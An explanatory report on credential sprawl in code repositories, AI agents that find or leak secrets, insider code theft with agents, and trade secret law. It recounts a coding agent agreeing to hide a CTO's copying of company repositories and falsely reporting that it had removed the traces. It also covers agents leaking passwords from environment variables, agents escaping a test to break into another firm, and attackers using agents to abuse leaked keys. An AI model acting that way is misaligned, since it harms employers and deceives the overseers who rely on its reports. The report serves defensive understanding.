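Official instructions sometimes encourage developers to leave keys in files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol that show keys typed directly into configuration files. The protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. In 2025 the company found 24,008 credentials in public configuration files for the protocol on GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked.

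Deleting a credential from the code doesn't remove it from the repository, because Git, the program most programmers use to track changes, keeps every saved version. Anyone who copies the repository normally gets all of these versions, including those that contain the credential. The owner can rewrite the history to take the credential out, but copies that other people have already made will still contain it. The owner has to cancel the credential to make it useless to anyone who has one of those copies.

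In October 2026, attackers took cloud and AI credentials from both the source code and the version history of hundreds of GitHub repositories, according to Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026).

Credentials also accumulate on the machines where programmers write and build software. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build servers. It found 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each working one appeared in about eight places on the same machine. It found more than ten credentials on 44% of the machines. An agent running on such a machine could read many of the files that contain these credentials.

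### How many are exposed, and for how long

The most widely quoted figure is GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells credential scanners, so it benefits from large numbers, but it publishes its counting rules. It counts every match for keys with a distinctive format. For types that are easier to confuse with ordinary text, it counts a credential only if it judges the first occurrence to be valid. It then uses machine learning to remove strings that only look like credentials, and leaves out repositories with abnormally high numbers. It recounted the years back to 2021 in the same way, so the increase doesn't come from a change of method.

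The total includes many credentials that no longer work, and it covers only public code. It grew mostly because there was more code to search. Public commits rose 43% to 1.94 billion, and the number of credentials per thousand commits fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8.

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suggests that developers take less care when they expect no outsider to read the code. Internal repositories may also be larger and connect to more systems, and companies that pay for credential scanning may not be typical. Still, at that rate, someone with permission to read all of a company's repositories could find credentials in about a third of them.

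A company's repositories can also expose its customers. In October 2025, thieves took 570 gigabytes of data from 28,000 repositories belonging to the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat. The data included passwords and network settings for some of the roughly 800 organisations affected. The thieves claimed to have used the credentials to get into customers' systems.

Many exposed credentials keep working for years. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. The report's headline wrongly applies this figure to all credentials leaked in 2022, though the retest covered only confirmed ones. The share still working was 66% for credentials confirmed in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

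These figures suggest that owners who cancel a credential mostly do so in the first year. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked, so owners cancelled only about one in twelve of those during 2025.

### Pattern scanners and models that read context

Scanners usually find credentials by searching for their formats. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix or include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, so scanners can identify them with few false matches. A password that an employee invented has no such marks. GitGuardian calls these credentials "generic", and they accounted for 44.6% of its 2025 total. Scanners can look for strings that seem random or appear next to a word like "password", but this can also flag harmless file identifiers and example passwords in documentation.

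A language model can use the surrounding code to judge what a string is for. It might distinguish a random-looking string that a program uses to log in to a database from one that only names a picture. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman (2025) used pattern rules to pick out possible credentials in 818 GitHub repositories, then used a model to decide which were real. The best model, a version of LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters that Rahman trained further for the task, beat the rules alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985 out of 1.

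That score is for sorting the candidates the rules picked out. Passwords the rules missed never reached the model, so this design does more to reduce false alarms than to find unusual credentials. A model this small can also run on a company's own computers, which keeps the passwords away from AI providers.

Scores can be much lower on other material. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on the code that live web applications send to users' browsers, using a reference set of 194 credentials. The best scanner, SecretSifter, had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 86.3%, or 151 credentials found, 43 missed and 24 false alarms. SecretFinder, which matches patterns without checking context, raised 1,402 false alarms. The same patterns give useful results on ordinary source code, but developers compress browser code before publishing it, which replaces meaningful names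 with random-looking identifiers.

An older, intermediate approach combines patterns with conventional machine learning. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) cites one such detector that reached 84% precision and 89% recall on 300 repositories. These results can't be ranked against each other because each study used different code. GitGuardian's *Secrets Detection Vendors* (2026) warns that even on the same data, the rules for matching and labelling results can reverse the ranking. For example, if one key appears in eight files, a scanner that finds it once has found everything if the rules count distinct keys, but only one-eighth if they count every occurrence.

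### Agents that look for credentials unprompted

An AI agent can find credentials without a scanner. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) describes how GitGuardian tested this with ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets a language model carry out simulated attacks. The researchers ran it with a Claude Sonnet model on an imitation GitHub repository containing nine fake credentials. They tried five versions of the task in 15 runs. Some versions told the agent to look for credentials, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

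The agent began searching in nine of the 15 runs, and in each of those it found eight of the nine credentials. One was a key that the researchers had deleted right after adding it, which the agent recovered from the code's history. It missed the credential in a commit no longer attached to any current version of the code. The model's own restrictions kept the agent from trying to use the credentials it found.

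Any competent security assessment includes a check for exposed passwords, so the agent inferred a normal part of the job. A company that asks an agent for a general review should expect it to read any credentials in the files, even if nobody mentioned them. Nine planted credentials in a purpose-built repository are too few to show how often such an agent would miss credentials, or report false ones, in a real codebase.

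Attackers already use the same framework. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that they had ARTEX search GitHub for companies' application credentials, which agents then used to act inside the companies' systems. In one case, an agent began taking data from a company's online credential store five minutes after starting its search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian. When some of its requests failed, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. Microsoft sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such threats, but the FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX a few days later. The FBI said some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three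 hours.

The logs that attackers' agents keep are not always reliable. Antipov reports that Amazon investigated campaigns to steal access keys for AI models and couldn't confirm all the successes the agents had logged.

A single credential can also lead back to a company's source code. *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (Schapiro, 2026) describes how the security startup Strix pointed its own hacking agent at the web addresses of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. The agent had no password and no source code. In about 25 minutes it found a working token in a public software package from March 2023, and the token gave administrator rights over Baseten's main product repository. The token had been working for more than three years, and Baseten replaced it by the next afternoon. Strix sells the agent, and one success doesn't show how often the agent finds nothing.

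Because these agents seek out credentials, defenders can plant decoys that raise an alarm when anyone touches them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a decoy in all 59 of the company's test runs, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, and an attacker who knows about them could tell an agent to be more careful.

### Agents that leak credentials while doing other work

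Agents can also expose credentials that their users wanted to protect. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file. It read all the environment variables on the computer instead and revealed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and many developers store passwords there to keep them out of the code. The assistant didn't need most of what it read. When an agent uses a model on a provider's servers, anything it reads normally also goes to the provider and may end up in saved transcripts.

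The news site TechRadar filed this story under NordLayer, a security company that is probably its source. NordLayer sells AI Scout, a product that shows employers which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*). The behavior is still plausible, since agents routinely try another way when a step fails.

A more common leak comes from saved command approvals in Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool asks permission before running a command, and users can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a hidden settings file. If the user commits that file to a public repository, the password becomes public.

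InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro, which sells security software for companies that use agents, found more than 1,100 cases in these files on GitHub and another 1,160 in version histories, shared settings and saved conversations. An ironPeak account by a security professional who had committed such a file with database passwords in it supports the finding. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had already described the problem in April.

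Assistants can also copy a credential directly. Endor Labs, another security vendor, says that assistants read a whole project to understand it, including configuration files, and may paste a working key into new code so that it runs. Developers can tell Git to leave a configuration file out of the repository, but the assistant can still read the file and copy its contents into one that Git does save.

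GitGuardian found credentials in 3.2% of the public commits that programmers made with Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But its monthly rates for Claude Code peaked at 31 credentials per thousand commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. A yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per thousand, can't be higher than the highest month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two sets of figures differently or made a mistake. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because for much of the year the Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines, so the assistant may have leaked credentials about as often per line as people did.

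Agents have published screenshots as well as credentials. On 29 September 2026, researchers at the company Glow described a pattern they call PixelLeak, in which agents helping with code reviews put screenshots of unreleased work in public GitHub repositories. ReversingLabs' *AI coding agents expose developer screenshots on GitHub repos* stresses that the agents were following instructions. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that the researchers found more than 13,000 images from 343 technology firms, showing customer records and unreleased features. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the images also showed billing records. ReversingLabs, which sells software supply-chain security tools, recommends that companies list everything their agents can access and publish.

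PixelLeak is hard to catch with the tools in this section because text scanners miss passwords and customer names in images. A company also cannot undo the exposure of an unreleased feature once a competitor has seen it.

### Remedies and their gaps

The easiest remedy is to block a commit that contains a credential before it reaches the repository. GitHub's Push Protection feature does this, and GitGuardian credits it with helping to keep the number of credentials per repository stable. It works best on formats it recognizes, so it is slow to cover keys from new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in public commits in 2025. Passwords with no fixed format are even harder to block. Blocking new commits also doesn't remove credentials already in the repository's history.

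Other credentials never pass through a commit. KeyDrift's *Clean repo, leaky build* (2026) explains how the process that turns source code into a web application can insert a key into the files users download, even if the repository contains no keys. KeyDrift sells a scanner for those files. Employees also paste passwords into chat messages and support tickets. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code repositories, and it rated more than half of these critical.

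A vault keeps credentials in one protected store, and programs fetch them when they run. This keeps the credentials out of the code, but a program must still prove to the vault that it is allowed to fetch them. If that proof is itself a credential, losing it can expose everything the program has permission to fetch. In the five-minute intrusion that Microsoft reported, the agent used a leaked application credential to get the data from Azure Key Vault. A vault also can't control a credential once a program or person has fetched it. Only 4% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data involved the same credential in both code and workplace tools, which the company takes as a sign that staff fetch credentials from vaults and then share them in chat.

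Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, which makes every leaked copy useless. Companies put it off because the same key may be in several programs, build systems and suppliers' settings, and cancelling it could break any of them. Long-lived credentials that should have been replaced made up 60% of the rule violations GitGuardian recorded among customers of its credential-management product. Many companies start with credentials that a tool has confirmed still work, but 46% of the credentials GitGuardian rates as critical are of types that no tool can check automatically.

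Regular rotation is also slow compared with an agent. If a company replaces a key every 30 days and the key leaks at a random moment, the leaked key will work for another 15 days on average. The agent in Microsoft's case needed five minutes. Rotation therefore has to start as soon as someone detects a leak.

Short-lived tokens shrink this window by expiring on their own. Under systems such as SPIFFE, a program proves its identity to a server and receives a token that may last only minutes or hours, so there is no permanent key to leave in the code. The token can still leak before it expires. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* showed in 2024 that popular open-source projects had accidentally published temporary GitHub tokens in files left over from building their software. If a token leaks at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that it will work for at least five more minutes is 92%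 for a one-hour token and 50% for a ten-minute token.

Older systems may not accept such tokens. An employee or agent with permission to request a token can get a new one whenever the last one expires, so the company still has to decide what each token allows its holder to do.

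## Employees and contractors who turn agents on their employer's code

An employee with permission to read a company's code can take it without a leaked password. Someone stealing a trade secret traditionally has to locate the valuable information, obtain it and remove it from the company. The American law firm Quinn Emanuel argues in its alert *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* that AI has reduced all three steps to "a simple conversation".

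The firm is referring mainly to assistants that answer employees' questions from company documents. Developers are in a different position because they usually keep a working copy of the code on their own machines. For a developer stealing code, an agent is most useful for finding what is worth taking and changing its form as it leaves the company.

### Locating, obtaining and removing code

Suppose a developer who works on invoices at an online shop plans to join a competitor. The code she works on is ordinary, but she has heard that the shop loses unusually little money to fraud. To learn why without an agent, she would have to find the fraud team's code, work out which version is in use and understand statistical methods she never studied.

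An agent can do most of this reading for her. It can map the product's components, as Mandiant's pipeline does in its first stage, and explain an unfamiliar method in terms she understands. It may also find material she did not know existed, such as an old experiment that answers a question the competitor is still working on.

Nobody has shown how well agents can identify the code that gives a product its edge. The benchmarks described earlier measure the search for flaws, where a crash or a repaired version of the program confirms the answer. There is no similar test for whether a piece of code gives a product this edge. An agent can recognise that a method differs from the public code it was trained on, but unusual code is not necessarily valuable. The evidence of its value is often outside the codebase, for example in sales figures or in the memories of engineers who tried other methods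 first.

Agents make less difference to obtaining the code, because an agent that uses the developer's account can open only what she could open herself. The exceptions come from the company's mistakes. Credentials left in files can extend her access, and a company-wide assistant may have wider permissions than the person using it. Quinn Emanuel warns that access rights often accumulate over years of growth, so an assistant can show an employee sensitive material that she "could never have located manually".

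Companies often hire contractors for only a few months, and contractors used to spend much of that time learning how the product worked. This limited what a dishonest contractor could take beyond copies of files they didn't fully understand. With an agent, a contractor can get an explanation of the whole product in the first week, and honest contractors would use one for the same reason.

Employees and contractors can now take a company's methods without copying the original files. An agent can restate a method as a page of plain English or rewrite it in another programming language, so that it looks nothing like the original. The law firm Akerman gives the example of a senior employee who has an AI tool turn six months of strategy documents into a ten-page plan for competing with the company, then resigns the next morning.

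A restated method is usually worth less than the code itself. The shop's fraud detection may depend on hundreds of thresholds that engineers adjusted over several years, and a page of explanation would leave most of them out. The competitor would still have to rebuild the system, test it and collect its own data. But it would know which approach works and could skip the ones the shop tried and dropped.

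Restatement also makes it harder to distinguish theft from ordinary experience. Engineers leave every job with knowledge they gained there, and many now gain it by asking an agent to explain the code. Akerman considers it largely unresolved what departing employees may keep when AI tools have mixed their personal skill with company information. It also stresses that using AI doesn't by itself prove wrongdoing.

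### Flaws that an employee keeps or sells

The three steps don't fit one kind of theft specific to software. An employee who learns of an unfixed vulnerability can say nothing and use it later, or sell it. The employee doesn't have to take any code, since a short description may be enough for a skilled buyer.

Agents reduce the skill an employee or contractor needs to find a serious flaw in the company's code, and an employee who knows the company's unwritten rules can direct them better than an outsider. Agents also lengthen the list of flaws that a company knows about but hasn't fixed. Cloudflare's harness has produced about 12,000 findings that passed its automatic checks. If many employees can read such a list, a dishonest one can pick a flaw from it without searching the code.

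The employer can also run agents, and may fix a flaw before the employee finds a buyer for it. But it can't rely on this, because different searches find different flaws. For example, Anthropic's coordinating agents found different flaws from those its independent agents found.

No public case appears to involve an employee who used an agent to find a flaw in the employer's code and then kept the flaw secret or sold it. In one older case without AI, Volodymyr Kvashuk, an engineer who tested Microsoft's online store, discovered that the store blocked test accounts from receiving physical goods but not digital gift cards. He took more than $10 million in gift cards and similar credit, according to the US Justice Department, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2020.

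Two other cases involved people whose work dealt with flaws in other companies' software. In 2022 HackerOne, which passes vulnerability reports from researchers to companies, dismissed an employee who had copied reports and submitted them to customers for extra rewards. In 2025 Peter Williams, who had managed an exploit-development unit at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker.

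Kvashuk and the HackerOne employee left a trail because they collected money from the companies whose flaws they used. Selling a flaw to a stranger may leave no such trail. If the buyer uses it a year later, investigators will probably treat the attack as an ordinary exploited vulnerability. Even if they suspect an employee, an outsider could have found the same flaw independently.

### Careless employees

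The best-known case of employees exposing code to an AI service involved no bad intent. In spring 2023, Samsung's semiconductor division let its staff use ChatGPT. The Economist Korea reported that the division recorded three leaks within about three weeks. Two employees had pasted in source code, one to fix an error and the other to improve a program that identifies faulty equipment. A third had submitted a meeting transcript to get a summary. In May, Samsung banned such tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on another company's servers.

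Nobody has shown that Samsung's code reached a competitor through ChatGPT. The harm was that Samsung lost control of the code its employees pasted. An agent isn't limited to what someone pastes, because it opens files by itself as it works. An employee who asks one to fix an error may send a provider dozens of files without having looked at any of them. Companies can reduce this risk by paying for a service whose provider agrees not to train on their data, but that agreement doesn't cover employees who use their own accounts.

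Newer data suggest that such carelessness is still common. Verizon found in 2026 that employees submit source code to outside AI services more often than any other type of data. This finding comes from monitoring software, which makes it more reliable than people's own accounts. Companies in Trellix's 2026 survey also attributed more insider incidents to carelessness than to deliberate abuse, but these were estimates, and a company may not always know whether an incident was deliberate.

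A lawsuit filed in Colorado in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell theft from ordinary use of an AI tool. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* reports that an advisory firm accuses a former employee of recording confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app before she left for a competitor. Many people use such apps only to avoid taking notes, so the firm's case probably depends on what she did with the recordings.

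### An agent that copied a startup's code

The clearest public case of an agent helping an insider take code involves Float Technologies, a four-person Copenhagen startup whose software helps households understand their electricity use. *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed the events from about 3 gigabytes of chat logs.

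On 14 January 2026, Float's chief technology officer asked Claude Code to copy all the data on his work computer. The agent proposed an automatic system that would also copy every Float repository to his private account, and it agreed to conceal the copying when he asked. 凤凰网's *初创科技公司CTO偷走公司全部代码，帮他干活的AI反手破案* (2026) also reports that he had already spent much of his working time, again with Claude's help, on ways to use the code for his own projects.

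The founders didn't notice the copying for three months. On 14 April they discovered that he had activated promotional AI credits worth up to about $100,000, which the company had been saving, and they dismissed him the next day. They then found the chat logs on his laptop and had their own Claude agent analyse them.

He admitted copying the data and said he regretted it, but said he had never profited from the code and had no specific plans to. He later refused to sign a statement that he no longer held any of Float's intellectual property, according to 凤凰网. A Danish court authorised a search of his home, but no court has ruled on Float's allegations. Float found no evidence that he took customer or partner data.

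The agent contributed little to finding the code or getting access to it in this theft, because the officer, as head of technology at a tiny company, already knew where the code was and could open all of it. The agent helped him get the code out by setting up copying that then ran without him. It wasn't essential, since an experienced programmer can copy a repository to another account in minutes with standard tools. But it may have mattered more to this officer, who had handed nearly all his programming to Claude and, according to 凤凰网, could hardly understand the results.

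Float concluded that an insider with agents can act "far faster and more quietly than before". The case supports "faster" better than "more quietly". The copying went unnoticed for three months, but at a company of four people, where ordinary copying might have gone unnoticed too. The agent also left a written record of what he asked for and when, which a conventional copying tool would not have done. Its work was unreliable as well. After his suspension, it reported removing all traces of the copying when it hadn't.

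Anthropic told Bloomberg that some of the requests broke its rules and that it had since strengthened its safeguards. A newer Claude model reportedly refused when an employee retried the requests for concealment. Such refusals would help in a case this blatant, but a plain request to back up a company's repositories is harder to refuse because companies make such requests themselves.

### Cases in which AI played a smaller part or none

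Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in a New York state court in November 2026. Dorsia alleges that he stole secrets and used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival startup, Rumor, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. The company also alleges that he ignored Claude's warnings that he would be "toast" if he brought confidential information with him.

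If the allegation is true, the engineer used Claude for advice on changing jobs. Dorsia's reported claims don't include Claude searching or copying the company's code. A chatbot's warnings can't stop someone who already has the files, but these warnings could hurt the engineer in court because they suggest he knew the risk.

An OpenAI employee was arrested in October 2026 over a recording device hidden in the company's offices. Prosecutors also accuse this employee of using AI chatbots to plan (Information Age, *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, 2026). The employee has pleaded not guilty, and the case doesn't concern code.

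In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers on its chatbot Grok, for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets. xAI alleges that he copied them to his own devices on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI discovered the copying after 17 days, in a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

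xAI also says that Li confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, with a criminal defence lawyer present. That makes the claim stronger than a bare accusation, though the account of the confession comes from xAI. The reported allegations don't mention any use of AI in the copying.

xAI had less success with a separate lawsuit against OpenAI. A judge dismissed it in June 2026 and didn't let xAI revise its complaint again. As Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports, xAI hadn't made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was receiving or using secrets that xAI's former staff had taken. By the end, xAI's theory had narrowed to a claim that Li disclosed some of its training techniques, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The dismissal didn't settle whether Li took the files.

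The largest claim about code comes from X Corp., Musk's social media company, which sued Yao Yue, its former head of infrastructure optimisation and performance, in December 2025. X alleges that she copied 6 million lines of source code to USB drives around the time it fired her in 2022, then used the code to start her own company, IOP Systems. Yue didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (Spoto, 2025).

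Part of X Corp.'s evidence is a former colleague's account. In passages of the complaint quoted in *X Sues Over Open Source “Exfiltration”* (2025), X Corp. alleges that Yue "bragged" about taking the code and that she pressed a director to finish a project to publish certain data logs. The company had begun that project before Musk bought it, so her interest in it is weak evidence of theft.

X Corp. doesn't allege that AI was involved, and capable coding agents didn't exist in 2022. But agents have since made a copy of that size far more useful. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about ten years of full-time work to read 6 million lines. An agent could read them once for about $1,500 at Mythos Preview's price, plus the cost of its output. Old code loses some value as products change, but a company whose code was stolen years ago can't assume the thief has already got all they can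 from it.

Only one of these code cases has led to a criminal conviction. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential material about the company's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August a judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

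Ding isn't known to have used AI to take the material, but his copying still got past Google's loss prevention systems, as Quinn Emanuel notes. A disorganised thief could therefore evade a very rich technology company's software before agents were available.

The civil complaints warrant particular caution because employers have more than one reason to file them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes companies turning to such lawsuits against competitors and former employees as they compete fiercely for AI engineers. A lawsuit can discourage other staff from leaving even if the employer never proves its claims.

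### New threat or wider use of old access

Security specialists disagree about whether agents create a new insider threat. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, argues that traditional controls aren't enough for software that can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues instead that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

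In June 2026, DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, published the results of two controlled simulations with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. In one, the agent summarised business records in a draft email. In the other, it gathered selected files and transferred them. The researchers used simple prompts and needed 10 to 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*. *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the same upper limit for the whole sequence from access to transfer.

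The short duration is limited evidence that agents speed up theft, because an employee who knows which files to take could also copy them by hand in half an hour. DTEX's researchers chose the material, and neither task required the agent to work out which parts of a large codebase were valuable. That search is where an agent should save a thief the most time.

The demonstration's design fits Cosgrove's view better, because the agent used access the employee already had and didn't exploit a software flaw. Float's officer didn't need new permissions either. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) explains that Cowork runs on the employee's machine, reads their files and browses the web while logged in as them. The possible damage therefore depends on what the agent can read and what it is allowed to do.

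Schuett's main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Those agents went beyond their instructions, so narrower permissions for employees would not have prevented the intrusion. This problem is new, but it differs from the risk posed by an employee whose agent does exactly what it is told.

For employees who direct agents, the amplifier view is mostly right. If the online shop stopped the invoice developer from reading the fraud team's code, her agent couldn't explain it to her. The fraud team's own developers would keep their access, but they already understand the code, so an agent would help them much less. Agents help most when employees have access to code they don't understand, and companies can reduce how much of that code employees can read by restricting access.

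Developers often need to read other teams' code to reuse it or trace a fault, so giving them broad access to a company's code saves time. It was also fairly safe while few people could make sense of code they didn't work on, so it isn't clear that companies had granted access too widely before agents. Agents have made the same permissions riskier. A company that reviewed its access rights in 2022 and found them reasonable might reach a different conclusion today.

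### Why agent-assisted theft might go unseen

There is very little public evidence of agent-assisted code theft. Float is the only case here in which an agent reportedly copied an employer's code, and no court has tested Float's account. None of the cases shows an agent finding valuable material that an employee didn't know about and restating it in a new form, which is what Quinn Emanuel's lawyers worry about most.

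It may be rare for employees and contractors to use agents to steal code. A developer who wants a company's code can already copy the files, and may not care whether the copies look like the original. Most employees are also honest, and better tools don't change that.

Employees who misuse agents on their employer's code may go unnoticed because honest employees use agents in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 developers each ask an agent about unfamiliar code ten times a week, and monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of these requests. Security staff would have about 100 false alarms to check every week. Alex Desmond of DTEX told CyberScoop that if an employee normally downloads sensitive files for work, another download is a weak warning sign.

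Employers may also lack the records to establish what happened. Akerman notes that a browser's history can show that someone visited an AI service but not necessarily what they pasted or received. If a company doesn't record its agents' prompts, it may be unable to tell whether an employee ordered a leak, the agent made a mistake, or an outsider planted instructions for the agent. It could then mistake a theft for carelessness or a technical fault.

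A restated method is hard to recognise even after a competitor starts using it. The online shop can't see the program a rival runs on its own servers. If the rival's fraud losses fell, the cause could be theft, good engineering or hiring someone with relevant experience.

Court records will take years to provide better evidence. X Corp. sued Yue about three years after firing him, and Ding was convicted a little over two years after his last known copying. With similar delays, a case against an employee who used an agent to take code in 2026 might not reach judgment until 2028 or later.

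## How trade secret law treats code taken or rebuilt with AI

Trade secret law protects information in any form, so an employee can break the law without copying any code. Employers usually find it harder to prove a violation than to show that the law applies.

### What the owner has to prove

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. States have similar laws, and owners often sue under both.

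The owner must first show that it has a trade secret. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), this can be almost any technical or business information, including code and methods, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The invented online shop's fraud detection would probably qualify if the shop limits access to it, but its login page probably wouldn't, since any competent programmer could write one.

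Coding agents may reduce the amount of code that qualifies as a trade secret. If an agent could write an equivalent program from a one-sentence description, a defendant might argue that competitors could readily have discovered the original. Courts haven't settled how widely that argument applies. A secret can also lose its value without leaking. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over methods of labelling road data for self-driving trucks. Those methods may be much less useful to a company that uses newer machine-learning designs.

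The owner must then show misappropriation, which means wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use. Acquisition is wrongful if it involves improper means such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty to keep the information secret. For insiders, disclosure and use often matter more, because a developer whose job includes reading the code has acquired it lawfully. She still can't disclose it or use it for herself if she knows she received it under a duty of confidentiality.

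Under this act, reverse engineering and independent development are proper means of acquiring a trade secret. A competitor that buys a program and has an agent reconstruct the source code from the compiled copy is generally not liable under the act, though a licence agreement or copyright law may prohibit this. A former employee who gives the agent the confidential source code has no such protection.

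It is less clear who is liable when an agent takes code that nobody told it to take, because the act's tests depend on what a person knew or had reason to know. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon calls court guidance on such incidents uncertain.

### European and British law

The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive defines a secret in much the same way, and each member state applies it through its own laws. Britain adopted matching regulations in 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU. British owners can also sue for breach of confidence, an older claim that judges developed.

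The directive forbids selling goods whose design or functioning "significantly benefits" from a misused secret, as Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *One narrow but fast-growing scenario*. Claude wrote the report that Hetzscholdt published, so the report is a weak authority on the law, but the quoted phrase comes from the directive itself. The phrase fits a rebuilt program well because it doesn't require the program to resemble the original. A court would first have to accept that software counts as goods, which is doubtful for a program that customers only use online.

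European owners can recover their losses, but the directive doesn't require courts to award punitive damages. It also protects more whistleblowers than the American act, since it covers anyone who reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest, including to the press.

### A product rebuilt to look different

Suppose the shop's invoice developer gives an agent the fraud team's code and asks for a program that does the same job in another language, with a new structure and new names. She then takes the new program to a competitor. Under the American act, this is probably use of the shop's secret without consent, even if the program doesn't look like the original, because the agent worked from the confidential method.

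Copyright would help the shop less, because it protects the way programmers express a method but not the method itself. Compulife, which sells life insurance software, sued competitors who had copied 84% of a program's code. The trial court found that only 27 of the 347 lines were both copied and protected, and rejected the copyright claim. In 2024 an appeals court ordered the trial court to reconsider, because the arrangement of the code might be protected too.

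Companies sometimes avoid copyright problems by having one team describe what a program does and another write new code from the description. An agent could do both jobs in an afternoon. The method works if the description comes from using a product that anyone can buy. If it comes from confidential source code, the description may contain the trade secret, and the new program would then be built on that secret.

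The shop's case would depend heavily on how it defined its secret. In Judge Edward Davila's 2019 opinion in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, a dispute between self-driving car companies, WeRide claimed its source code as the secret rather than the code's functions. That helped it answer the objection that other companies had written software with the same functions. A rebuilt program might contain none of the shop's source code, so the shop would also need to claim the underlying method, such as its particular combination of warning signs and thresholds. If it claimed fraud detection in general, it would be claiming public knowledge.

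WeRide described its own algorithms for making maps, including the factors they took into account. Davila found that precise enough, so WeRide didn't have to list specific lines of code.

No court seems to have ruled on an insider who used AI to make a deliberately different copy, and Hetzscholdt's report found no such decision as of October 2026. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026 over a related issue, the startup Runlayer alleges that Rippling, a potential customer, saw its source code under a confidentiality agreement and then built "almost a 1 to 1 copy", according to The Next Web's *Runlayer showed Rippling its source code*. No court has tested the allegation, and a close copy would be easier to prove than a disguised one.

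### Proving use when no text matches

Without access to the competitor's program, the shop would have to start with indirect evidence. The WeRide case shows how far a company can get with such evidence. WeRide's hardware director, Kun Huang, left in August 2018. Ten weeks later, his new employer showed a video of a car with nobody in the driver's seat stopping for pedestrians and passing slower vehicles.

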